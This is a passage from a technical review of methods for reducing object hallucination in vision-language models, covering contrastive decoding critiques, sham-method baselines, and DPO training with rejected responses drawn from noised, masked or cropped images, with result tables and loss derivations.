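With the noised photo, the model mostly answered "No", so subtracting the scores from that photo pushed its answers toward "Yes". On COCO, the model had been saying "Yes" too rarely, so this shift brought its answers closer to an even split and accuracy rose. On the adversarial GQA questions, it was already saying "Yes" too often, and accuracy fell.

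Half of the questions concern absent objects, so the table's accuracy figures and shares of "Yes" answers can be used to calculate how often the model claimed to see something that wasn't there. On COCO this was about 2 percent with the intact photo, 1.5 percent with the noised photo, and 8 percent with VCD. On GQA the figures were about 23, 20 and 35 percent. So noise didn't bring out extra hallucinations for VCD to subtract, and VCD produced many more. Leng and colleagues had seen hallucinations increase under noise. The task may explain the difference, since a model asked about a chair it can't make out can simply answer "No".

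Yin and colleagues trace the failure to the assumption that hallucinations come from the prior. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a photo. With 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise, it counted three, two and none. With VCD, it again answered four. The model probably hadn't connected the word "uncut" to the right parts of the picture. This is like case 2 above, where the wrong answer depended on the photo and noise weakened it.

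To test whether the shift alone could explain the gains, they built two sham methods that can't improve perception. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On random COCO questions, VCD scored 88.6 percent, the sham prompt 87.6 percent, and the sham output rule 89.6 percent. On a larger LLaVA, both sham methods beat VCD. A gain of this size on COCO is therefore no evidence of better perception, though these results don't prove that VCD works the same way as the sham methods.

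The plausibility constraint accounts for another part of the gains. Leng and colleagues used random sampling as their baseline, which sometimes selects a low-probability answer. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent, so sampling produces the wrong answer, "Yes", about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "No", so the model always answers correctly.

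On GQA, the constraint alone, with no second photo and no subtraction, raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points. (The paper's text gives about 2.5, which its table doesn't support.) VCD with the constraint gained 1.3 to 2.8 points. For the smaller LLaVA, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on popular and adversarial questions, but VCD was 1.2 points ahead on random ones. The constraint therefore explains much, but not all, of the improvement over sampling. This agrees with results from Leng and colleagues, whose score on another hallucination test rose from 592 to 635 when they tightened $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5.

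VCD did worse on free descriptions, which have no "Yes" bias to exploit. With greedy decoding, it raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6 to 25.4 percent. *ClearSight* also reports worse captions on another benchmark, NoCaps, but gives the loss as 19 percent in one place and 45 percent in another.

### Does the critique hold for other models and ablations?

The same ablation can push two models in opposite directions. In *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024) found that damaged photos led LLaVA-1.5 to favor "No", but InstructBLIP, another open model of that period, leaned toward "Yes". Subtraction should then push InstructBLIP toward "No", and the original VCD results are consistent with this. On random COCO questions, InstructBLIP found 79 percent of the present objects both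 before and after VCD, while the share of its "Yes" answers that were correct rose from 82 to 89 percent. These figures imply that it answered "Yes" about 45 percent of the time with VCD, down from 48 percent without it.

Lee and colleagues also compared four ways of changing the photo, across three models and four sets of yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy was 78.5 percent without correction, 81.0 percent with noise, 82.1 percent with no image and 82.4 percent with a very coarse version of the photo. It was 81.4 percent when an image editor inserted the object in question, which is strictly replacement rather than ablation. Every method corrected more answers than it spoiled, though each spoiled some. The baseline scores for LLaVA-1.5 are close to those that Leng and colleagues got by sampling, so the constraint probably accounts for part of these gains too.

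The results for masking the main objects look better. On adversarial POPE questions, Chen, Liu and Qiu raised LLaVA-1.5 from 77.4 to 81.9 percent, while VCD reached 79.4. They don't report how often the model said "Yes", but the change can be estimated from their accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines the share of present objects found with the share of "Yes" answers that are correct). The rate rose by roughly 2.5 points with VCD and by less than one point with the object masks, so the shift toward "Yes" doesn't explain the improvement from masking, although the constraint may explain some of it.

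### Measuring the correction directly

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. It first repeats the comparison on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5, separating correct "Yes" answers from false ones.

| | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 74.36% | 8.11% | 83.12% |
| VCD (noised photo) | 76.64% | 10.36% | 83.14% |
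| SID (low-attention tokens kept) | 78.31% | 8.91% | 84.70% |
| ICD (disturbed instruction) | 72.91% | 7.02% | 82.94% |
| AvisC (high-attention tokens kept) | 76.02% | 7.04% | 84.49% |

VCD raised both true and false positives, as Yin and colleagues had described, while ICD lowered both. Only AvisC raised true positives and lowered false positives. SID nevertheless had the highest accuracy, so ranking by accuracy alone would put it ahead of AvisC.

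*CONCOR* uses multiple-choice questions instead of yes-or-no ones. For each of 2,000 COCO photos, the model has to choose which of five named objects is visible. The four false options are the object that most often accompanies something in the photo, one that fits the scene, one that doesn't, and one chosen at random. Each question appears five times with the options in different positions, because models often favor certain letters. The benchmark uses the scores for the first answer token in both runs, before the plausibility constraint removes anything. This mostly isolates the effect of the subtraction, since neither earlier text in the answer nor a preference for "Yes" can influence the scores.

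Their measure, the contrastive grounding margin, is $\Delta(g) - \Delta(h)$ from the derivation above, averaged over the false options. A positive margin means the subtraction helps the true option over the false ones. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| | Mean margin | Questions with a positive margin | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=3$ |
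|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Increasing $\alpha$ makes the correction larger without changing its direction. This helped ICD and AvisC, whose corrections were almost always in the right direction, and hurt VCD and SID. SID has a large average margin, but its correction is in the wrong direction on about a quarter of the questions, and making it stronger does more damage there. When choosing an ablation, how often the margin is positive therefore matters more than its average size.

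AvisC also shows that contrastive decoding can work even when the ablation lowers the false options' scores, as long as it lowers the true option's score more. On the answers AvisC corrected, the true option's score fell by 17.4 on average and the strongest false option's by 16.2. The usual explanation, that false options keep their scores, is therefore too simple.

These results support Yin and colleagues' criticism of VCD. Noise failed even on a test where answering "Yes" can't help, so the shift toward "Yes" isn't its only problem. But Yin and colleagues' conclusion that the gains of contrastive decoding in general are unrelated to reducing hallucination is too strong. SID, one of the methods they criticized, does increase both correct and incorrect "Yes" answers on POPE, but here it corrected more than three times as many errors as it introduced.

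There are two reasons to be cautious about these rankings. First, the negative result for VCD may partly reflect weak noise. *CONCOR* used 500 steps of noise, while Leng and colleagues used 999 on POPE, and Lee and colleagues found that stronger damage generally worked better. Second, *CONCOR* tested only versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both old models from 2023, and the results vary even between these two. ICD was reliable on LLaVA-1.5 but cut the accuracy of the smaller InstructBLIP from 47.2 to 41.7 percent and that of the larger one from 21.8 to 12.8 percent. AvisC and SID improved all four models tested, and AvisC had the largest mean margin on each.

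A good margin on single words doesn't guarantee good captions. In free descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, the share with a hallucination was 46.4 percent with ordinary decoding, 39.0 percent with SID, 40.2 percent with ICD and 48.0 percent with AvisC. Part of the reason is that subtraction affects every word, not only the names of objects. All the contrastive methods the researchers checked made the text more descriptive, and descriptive text seems to lead to more hallucinations. When they had the model continue from a sentence full of colors and adjectives, 31.7 percent of the continuations contained a hallucinated object, compared with 20.0 percent after a neutral sentence. The rate per object barely changed (24.1 against 23.7 percent), but the model mentioned more objects after the descriptive sentence, so it had more opportunities to be wrong.

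### Training on contrastively decoded text

A model can be trained on the better answers from contrastive decoding so that it no longer needs the second run. Favero and colleagues did this with DPO. For each photo and prompt, they sampled the chosen response with M3ID and the rejected response from the same model without the image. The pairs need no human labels. On captions by the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID alone reduced hallucinated objects by 25 percent, and adding DPO raised the reduction to 28 percent. On POPE, accuracy improved by 21 percent with M3ID alone and 24 percent with DPO. Training added only a little to the gains from decoding, but a trained model can write at normal speed.

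What such training teaches depends on everything the ablation changed. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the VCD formula (leaving out the constraint) is equivalent to

$$p_{\text{CD}}(w) \propto p(w \mid x)\, e^{\alpha s(w)}, \qquad s(w) = \log p(w \mid x) - \log p(w \mid x').$$

This $s$ is the drop in log probability from the first section, applied to a single token. Contrastive decoding makes a token more likely in proportion to this drop, whatever caused it. The drop may occur because the altered image no longer contains evidence for the token, but also because the model answers "No" to blurry pictures, because it writes fewer adjectives when the image shows less detail, or because of missingness bias. The same holds when the missing input is a document instead of a photo.

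For example, suppose someone builds preference pairs from POPE-style questions, with LLaVA-1.5's VCD answers as chosen and its ordinary answers as rejected. Pairs exist only where the two answers differ. Yin and colleagues found that VCD changed far more answers from "No" to "Yes" than the reverse, so in most pairs "Yes" would be chosen and "No" rejected. DPO could then lower its loss by teaching the model to say "Yes", without improving how it uses the image. The same recipe might teach InstructBLIP to say "No".

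The pairs that Favero and colleagues used have a related weakness. A model without an image may write more generic text or mention that it can't see a picture, which would make the rejected responses recognizable from their wording alone.

Some of this is easy to check before training. One can count how many answers changed in each direction, compare the length and number of adjectives on both sides of each pair, and test whether an instruction such as "Answer Yes if possible" produces the same gains. Balancing the pairs by answer removes the simplest shortcut. Checking whether the chosen answers are right is harder because it requires labeled photos, and avoiding labels was one of the main reasons for using ablation.

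## Rejected responses written from damaged images

The first section introduced a simpler way to make training pairs, which skips the subtraction and uses the model's answer to the damaged photo as the rejected response. In most versions, DPO then trains the model on this answer and a better one, both paired with the intact photo.

Using responses to damaged images as rejected examples works as intended only if the damage brings out mistakes that the model also makes on intact photos. The model may instead write that the photo is blurry, describe the damage as part of the scene, or become vague. Training against such text teaches the model little, but it still lowers the loss. DPO measures how far a response's probability has moved from its starting point, so making remarks about blur even less likely can lower the loss, although the model hardly ever made them about clear photos.

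### Three methods from 2024

Pi and colleagues called their method bootstrapped preference optimization (BPO). They took about 168,000 chosen responses from three existing datasets, one of which consists of captions by GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision model. The model being trained wrote some of the rejected responses from noised image features. For others, its language component rewrote the chosen response to include common errors. After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 45.9 to 31.9 percent on the Object HalBench benchmark. Its score on MM-Vet, which tests a mix of visual skills, rose from 31.7 to 36.8.

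A control experiment suggests that the noise itself helped. The MM-Vet score was 32.4 when the model wrote the rejected responses from intact photos and 34.3 when it wrote them from noised features. In both cases the chosen responses came from the datasets and the rejected ones from LLaVA, so the difference in style between those sources can't explain the gap. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter out low-quality pairs.

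Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, introduced POVID, whose chosen responses are 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data. GPT-4V added plausible errors to these answers to produce one set of rejected responses. The model being trained generates the second set from noised photos, so this set changes during training. At each position, the model receives the noised photo and the chosen response up to that point, and its most probable next token is added to the rejected response. The rejected response therefore follows the chosen one closely and differs only where noise changes the model's prediction.

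On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 66.8 to 39.6 percent with the GPT-4V edits alone, to 50.4 percent with the noised photos alone, and to 31.8 percent with both. The noised photos alone lowered accuracy on POPE from 85.9 to 85.2 percent. Oddly, the published loss scores the second set of rejected responses with the noised photo attached, so it penalizes errors about noisy photos instead of clear ones. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, report that the public code uses a different loss, which they write with the intact photo.

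Self-training on image comprehension (STIC) builds preference pairs without existing answers. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024) started from 6,000 unlabeled photos in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*. The model wrote the chosen descriptions by following a long prompt that covered the subjects, setting, mood and colors in turn. About half of the rejected descriptions came from photos with distorted colors or low resolution. The rest came from intact photos and "bad" prompts, such as a request to include imaginary objects.

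STIC raised LLaVA-1.6's average score on seven benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.7. None of the seven specifically tests hallucination, and the gain includes the effects of a second round of training and of having the model describe the image before answering. The rejected responses contributed to the gain on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, where the model scored 68.9 before STIC, 71.8 after training without them, and 75.3 with them. But this comparison removed all the rejected responses at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of the damaged photos from that of the bad prompts.

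### What models write about damaged photos

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model continues the words "there are knife and" about a photo of a knife and a plate. With moderate noise in the photo, "fork" becomes more probable than the correct word, "plate". With heavier noise, "pixel" becomes the most probable word. Only the moderate noise produces a useful rejected response. Amirloo and colleagues found it difficult to choose one noise level that suited every image.

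The examples Deng and colleagues print have similar problems. When the colors were distorted in a photo of a skier in a blue and yellow jacket, the model described a purple jacket and a purple sky. This accurately describes the distorted photo and has nothing to do with the language prior. Given low-resolution photos, the model mentioned a "motion blur effect" and a blurred background. The chosen descriptions also have a recognizable style, because the long prompt leads the model to discuss the setting and then the mood. A model could learn to prefer that style without making better use of the photo.

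Amirloo and colleagues measured how often the rejected response differed in meaning from the chosen one. With all image tokens hidden, about 93 percent differed. In the other 7 percent, the model had probably guessed the answer or memorized it, since the questions came from its training data. With noised photos, more than 99 percent differed, but this was not an improvement, because the model mostly wrote that the photo was too blurry or noisy to answer the question. A filter that only checks for a difference in meaning would keep all of these responses.

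*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested much milder changes. It used LLaVA-1.5's answer to the intact photo as chosen and its answer to an altered photo as rejected, and discarded pairs with identical answers, which removed about half of the 16,000 pairs. Moderate noise raised the MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 37.2, but just flipping the photos raised it to 33.7, which also raises doubt about whether the altered photos need to lose information. Flipping may still have removed some useful information, because many of the questions were about text in the photo, and flipped text is harder to read.

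That explanation works less well for POPE, which asks about objects. All six alterations raised accuracy from 85.9 percent to between 86.5 and 86.8 percent, and flipping the image did as well as adding moderate noise. A flipped photo still shows every object, so this gain probably doesn't come from suppressing errors that appear when objects are hidden. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model less likely to choose bad tokens at random, and GPT-4 rated its sampled answers as more consistent. The trained model also wrote longer answers, which may have helped on benchmarks that GPT-4 grades.

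### Keeping the two responses similar

Amirloo and colleagues designed a method called bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS) to keep the model from remarking that the image is blurry. It leaves the pixels unchanged and hides about 99 percent of the image tokens from the language model. The software cuts off each sentence of the chosen response at a random point, and the model completes it. Each new sentence starts from the original text, so an error in one sentence does not carry over into later ones.

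The software then uses a model to measure how similar the result is in meaning to the chosen response. If the two are too similar, it tries again, making up to five attempts in all. The last attempt doesn't use the chosen text as guidance. In short answers, the opening "Yes" or "No" often reveals the rest, so the software swaps that word half the time.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.6 after training on 5,000 examples. The second column is GPT-4o's score, given with access to the photo, for how few hallucinations the answers contain. The third is the share of the objects in a photo that the model mentions, which would fall if the model avoided errors by writing less.

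| Source of rejected responses | POPE accuracy | Hallucination score (higher is better) | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4% | 2.75 | 68.1% |
| BDHS with noised photos | 88.6% | 2.48 | 75.2% |
| BDHS with hidden tokens | 88.8% | 2.71 | 75.6% |
| BDHS with hidden tokens, generated during training | 88.8% | 2.99 | 74.1% |
| GPT-4V edits | 88.2% | 2.93 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4V edits and POVID's noised photos | 88.3% | 2.64 | 69.4% |

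POPE accuracy rose by about two points in every case, even with noised photos, so it is a weak measure of the quality of the rejected responses. Noised photos made the model's hallucination score worse than it was before training. Hidden tokens helped only when the model generated new responses during training. Adding POVID's noised photos to the GPT-4V edits also made the score worse, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found on LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues think the reason may be that POVID predicts one token at a time, which can change half of a phrase and leave nonsense. Such nonsense is easy to reject and unlike anything the model would normally write.

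Performance dropped when the rejected responses had obvious signs of error, such as an added sentence stating that the response is factually incorrect, and when a weaker language model inserted the errors. A reward model trained on the subtler GPT-4V edits picked the chosen response in 99 percent of held-out pairs. It did so in only 24 percent of pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people had corrected a model's mistakes, although guessing would give 50 percent. The reward model had probably learned to detect editing, since the edited text is the rejected response in the first dataset and the chosen one in the second.

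### HII-DPO: removing one object and changing one sentence

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove one kind of object from a photo and leave the rest of the scene, which still suggests that the object should be there. They call the results hallucination-inducing images. The GroundingDINO detection program first searches each photo for 80 kinds of everyday object. The software then masks the objects of one kind and searches again, repeating both steps until the detector finds no more of them.

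The researchers then have the model they plan to train describe each masked photo ten times, and they keep the photo only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. This selects photos that often cause that model to hallucinate, such as a bathroom with the sink masked. It also filters out photos where the model only describes the damage.

To make the pairs, the model describes the selected photos sentence by sentence, and the detector checks whether each object the model mentions is visible. The two responses in a pair share the same opening and differ in the sentence that follows. The chosen sentence is accurate, and the rejected one mentions at least one object that the detector can't find.

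Unlike the earlier methods, HII-DPO attaches the masked photo to both responses during training. The same model wrote both responses from that photo, so a remark about the mask could appear in either. The drawback is that the model trains on masked photos. In one example from the paper, the original LLaVA describes a bench and a person in a park, while the trained model describes a tree trunk and praises its "striking contrast" with the black background. The trained model no longer invents the bench, but it treats the mask as part of the scene.

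The shared opening, or prefix, has an exact effect on the DPO loss. Write $c$ for the prefix, $s_w$ for the accurate sentence and $s_l$ for the hallucinated one. Log probabilities add up over the tokens, so

$$h(c, s_w) - h(c, s_l) = \big[h(c) + h(s_w \mid c)\big] - \big[h(c) + h(s_l \mid c)\big] = h(s_w \mid c) - h(s_l \mid c).$$

The prefix shared by the chosen and rejected descriptions cancels in the loss, so the model can't lower its loss by learning how the chosen descriptions begin, what order they follow or what tone they take before the two diverge. Training also doesn't lower the probability of the correct sentences that a full rejected description would contain. In BDHS, the shared text doesn't cancel completely, because the text shared in later sentences follows earlier sentences that differ between the two responses.

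The two final sentences can still differ in length or vagueness, and the accurate one may mention fewer objects. A shared prefix also does not force the model to use the photo, since Wang and colleagues found that DPO can learn from the text alone.

### How much the masked photos add

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) introduced the sentence-level method, SENTINEL, which trains on ordinary photos and so allows a useful comparison. Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench and on their own benchmark of about 800 masked photos, chosen because several models hallucinated the missing object.

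| | Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination | Masked photos: descriptions mentioning the missing object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7% | 68.6% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 38.8% |
| HII-DPO with randomly chosen objects masked | 9.3% | 37.2% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 18.8% |

On Object HalBench, SENTINEL achieved nearly all of HII-DPO's improvement without masking anything. HII-DPO's lead of 1.5 points is smaller than the effect of some minor settings. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 raised HII-DPO's hallucination rate from 4.0 to 7.2 percent. Using whole responses instead of single sentences raised it to 12.5 percent. This supports using a shared prefix, although the sentence-level version also produces more pairs per photo.

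The masked photos made a larger difference on the second benchmark. HII-DPO's improvement over SENTINEL there seems to come from selecting objects that the model tends to hallucinate, not just from training on similar masks. The version with randomly chosen objects also trained on masks, but it did only about as well as SENTINEL.

The method also worked on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 15.0 to 2.8 percent, and it mentioned the missing object in 17.4 percent of descriptions of masked photos, down from 47.0 percent. Before training, it wrongly answered "Yes" only 3.6 percent of the time when asked directly whether that object was visible, so it could usually tell that the object wasn't visible but often mentioned it anyway in a longer description. Its MM-Vet score fell from 72.0 to 69.8, while the LLaVA models' scores rose slightly.

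Yang and colleagues explain the method with Bayes' rule. Let $z = 1$ mean that an object is present and $z = 0$ that it is absent, with $v$ the photo and $x$ the text so far. Then

$$\log \frac{p(z=1 \mid x, v)}{p(z=0 \mid x, v)} = \log \frac{p(v \mid z=1, x)}{p(v \mid z=0, x)} + \log \frac{p(z=1 \mid x)}{p(z=0 \mid x)}.$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the photo, and the second is the language prior. Training on masked photos can succeed by making the model respond more strongly to visual evidence or by weakening the prior.

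These two solutions have different effects on ordinary photos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text about a bathroom gives odds of 9 to 1 that there is a sink, and the masked photo gives odds of 1 to 3. The combined odds are 3 to 1, so the model mentions a sink. Weakening the prior to even odds lowers the combined odds to 1 to 3 and fixes the error. But if a photo shows a real sink, partly hidden, and the visual evidence is 2 to 1 in favor, the same change lowers the model's confidence from 95 to 67 percent, and it will leave out more real sinks.

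Yang and colleagues acknowledge that weakening the prior can hurt performance. Their main results include counts of hallucinated objects but not of real objects the model leaves out. LLaVA's scores on general visual questions changed little, so a severe loss is unlikely. But a model can answer most such questions correctly and still write less complete descriptions.

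## Preference pairs in which only the image changes

Response pairs can change how a model writes without teaching it to use the photo. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, ran the same DPO training with and without images on Bunny, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about photos, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 6. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28, and training without images did about as well or slightly better.

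Both gains were small, so the comparison is rough. It shows only that the training worked equally well without photos, not that the trained model ignores photos when it answers questions.

### Why the DPO loss allows this

DPO compares two responses to the same input, and its loss falls whenever the model comes to prefer the chosen response more strongly, whatever the reason. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference into two parts. Let $x$ be the full input, $x'$ the same request without the photo, and $s(y)$ the drop in a response's log probability when the photo goes missing, as in the first section. Then

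$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x')}{\pi(y_l \mid x')} + \big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the model's preference given the text alone, and the bracketed term is what the photo adds. The DPO loss depends only on their sum.

Suppose training raises the preference for the accurate description of the dinner table by 2. The model may have learned to check the photo for forks, which increases the bracket, or to avoid writing "fork" after "a plate, a knife and", which increases the text-only term. The loss is the same in both cases. Text alone is often enough to raise the preference because the responses in ordinary preference data often differ more in wording and style than in what they claim about the image, as Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*.

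### The three terms of mDPO

mDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms of equal weight. Write $h(y \mid x)$ for the change in a response's log probability since the start of training, and let $x'$ now be the request with a damaged photo. The image term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid x) - h(y_w \mid x')]\big).$$

Rearranging the logarithms gives

$$h(y_w \mid x) - h(y_w \mid x') = s_\theta(y_w) - s_{\text{ref}}(y_w),$$

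where $s_\theta$ is the drop for the model in training and $s_{\text{ref}}$ the drop for the frozen copy. The image term therefore rewards any increase in how much the response depends on the photo.

In the first section's example, the accurate description had a log probability of −6 with the photo and −10 without it, a drop of 4. If training moves these values to −5.5 and −10.5, the drop becomes 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the image term falls from 0.693 to 0.644. Moving them to −7 and −12 also makes the drop 5 and lowers the term by the same amount, although the accurate description is now less probable with the photo than before training.

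The anchor penalizes this second outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w \mid x) - \delta\big),$$

with $\delta = 0$ by default. It comes to 0.668 when the description's log probability rises to −5.5 and 0.744 when it falls to −7. Wang and colleagues write that the anchor forces the chosen response's reward to stay positive, but it is a penalty, which a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh.

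The table shows their results for Bunny. Unless it says otherwise, mDPO used a small crop of the photo as the rejected image.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three terms) | 2.96 | 27.0% |
| mDPO, larger crop | 2.92 | 33.7% |
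| mDPO, random other photo | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| mDPO, mild alterations | 2.82 | 32.3% |

On MMHalBench, the anchor alone added 0.08 to DPO's score and the image term alone added 0.22, but together they added 0.68. This is probably because, without the anchor, the model can lower the image term by making the accurate response less probable under both photos.

Wang and colleagues also tried an anchor that lowered the probability of the rejected response, which left the results about the same. When they added another that lowered the accurate response's probability under the cropped photo, the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 29.3 to 34.7 percent. So the method's benefit does not seem to come from making the model do worse on damaged photos.

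About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise about the photo, one of the benchmark's eight question types. DPO averaged 1.50 on these questions and mDPO averaged 4.17. Rejecting a false premise usually requires looking at the photo, but a model that contradicts users more often would also score higher on them. On questions about the attributes of objects, the untrained model scored 3.92, DPO 3.25 and mDPO 3.08. Each type has only about a dozen questions, so these scores are noisy, but they don't suggest that the model got better at seeing in general.

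### Fewer errors or fewer objects

A model can avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer objects overall. AMBER, a benchmark of about 1,000 photos with labeled objects, therefore measures both hallucination and coverage, the share of the labeled objects that a model mentions. After mDPO training, the share of Bunny's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 64.9 to 37.7 percent, and coverage fell from 75.6 to 67.4 percent. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor given the reduction in hallucination.

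A rough estimate from other figures in the same results is that the shorter lists account for about a fifth of the improvement. Of all the objects Bunny mentioned, 9.8 percent were invented before training and 4.9 percent after. For every 100 labeled objects, it therefore named about 76 real ones and 8.2 invented ones before training, and about 67 real ones and 3.5 invented ones after. If it had named 67 real objects at its original error rate, it would still have invented about 7.3.

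The rest may not come from better vision, though. The model dropped about 13 mentions per 100 labeled objects, about 8 of real objects and 5 of invented ones. It could have produced these figures just by leaving out whatever it was least sure of.

Reducing invented objects does not always lower coverage. On LLaVA-1.5, mDPO reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 7.4 to 4.4 percent, while coverage rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.4 percent. With ordinary DPO, coverage was higher, at 55.1 percent, but so was the share of invented objects, at 6.5 percent.

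### Which image to reject

Wang and colleagues explain their comparison of rejected images in terms of how hard each image is to distinguish from the original. A random photo is too easy to distinguish, while the mild alterations, borrowed from a method for learning image features, may not make the photo clearly worse. A small crop shares features with the original but lacks much of its information. They describe it as "cropping less than 20%" of the image, which could mean that they keep that much or remove it. Keeping less than 20% fits better with their remark that the result contains insufficient visual information.

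The MMHalBench scores only weakly support this ranking. The small crop scored 2.96, the larger crop 2.92 and the random photo 2.81, but untrained LLaVA-1.5 scores 2.11, 2.19 or 2.26 depending on the paper, so differences this small may come from the grading. Object HalBench separates the options better. With a random photo, 40.7 percent of descriptions had a hallucination, about the same as with no image term (40.3 percent). This fits the explanation that spotting an unrelated photo teaches the model little about details.

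Feng and colleagues proposed removing the image content that matters most. They made 30 copies of the photo, masked a random 9 percent of each, and kept the copy least similar to the original, as measured by CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors for comparison. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 on response pairs together with each of five kinds of image pair.

| Rejected image | MMHalBench score | AMBER: mentioned objects that were invented | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination |
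|---|---|---|---|
| No image pairs | 2.81 | 2.5% | – |
| Random blocks masked (30% of the photo) | 2.64 | 2.8% | 14.1% |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Randomly cropped | 2.69 | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 2.4% | 12.3% |
| Key content masked | 3.03 | 1.9% | 10.3% |

Training with rejected images made with blocks, rotation or crops gave worse results on MMHalBench than training without image pairs, so a badly chosen rejected image may be worse than none. Crops helped on AMBER, however.

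According to Feng and colleagues, the weaker options leave too much of the photo's content in place. The amount hidden can't explain why the blocks did worse, because they hide 30 percent of the photo and the best option hides only 9. The result probably depends on whether the mask covers something the response mentions. If the response is "each place has a plate and a knife" and the mask covers a curtain, the response is still true of the masked photo. The pair then trains the model to assign a lower probability to a true description. Rotation, which had the lowest MMHalBench score, does this in nearly every pair, since a tilted table still has plates and knives on it.

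Besides using different masks, PEA-DPO differs from mDPO in having no frozen copy or anchor and in dividing each response's log probability by its number of tokens. The image term becomes zero only when this average is 4.5 higher with the intact photo than with the masked one. To reach that gap, masking 9 percent of the photo would have to make each token about 90 times less probable on average, even though much of the response may still be true. The term probably stays above zero throughout training, but its low weight of 0.2 limits its influence.

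Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0 to 46.7 percent for the smaller LLaVA and from 51.0 to 50.0 percent for the larger one. Feng and colleagues argue that short answers don't explain their results, since their model mentioned 52.3 percent of the real objects on Object HalBench, compared with 54.5 and 43.3 percent for two competing methods that hallucinated more. The argument is fair for those two methods, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

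Other comparisons give different rankings. *MCM-DPO* (2025) trained models to write alt text, the short image descriptions that screen readers use. Noise did best on all four measures, while crops beat black images on one and lost on three. A middle level of noise worked best. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that noisy, similar and computer-generated images worked better than black or cropped ones. No option is consistently best across these studies, which differ in their models, losses and tasks. In several of them, the mildest and most drastic changes do worst, either because the response is still true of the changed image or because the rejected image is too easy to recognize.

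### Measuring whether context strengthens a preference

The image term measures how much one response depends on the photo. Ko and colleagues instead measure how much the preference between two responses depends on part of the input. They define a preference score

$$d(x) = \beta\,[h(y_w \mid x) - h(y_l \mid x)]$$

and call its change the contextual preference gain:

$$G = d(x) - d(x').$$

In their main experiments, $x$ contains a photo, a question and a helpful caption, and $x'$ leaves out only the caption, not the photo.

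This gain is close to zero after DPO, and models with a higher gain hallucinated less, though the gain may not be the cause. Ko and colleagues measured the gain on 2,000 training examples, using Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters. The values also clustered around zero after training with SimPO and RDPO, two variants of DPO.

Ko and colleagues call such models "context-blind", which is stronger than the measurement supports. Written out in terms of the drop $s$, with the caption as the missing part, the gain is

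$$G = \beta\big\{[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)] - [s_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - s_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]\big\}.$$

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the gain is zero for every pair, even if the model uses captions well. A gain near zero after training means that DPO did not increase the caption's influence on the preference, though the caption may still influence it.

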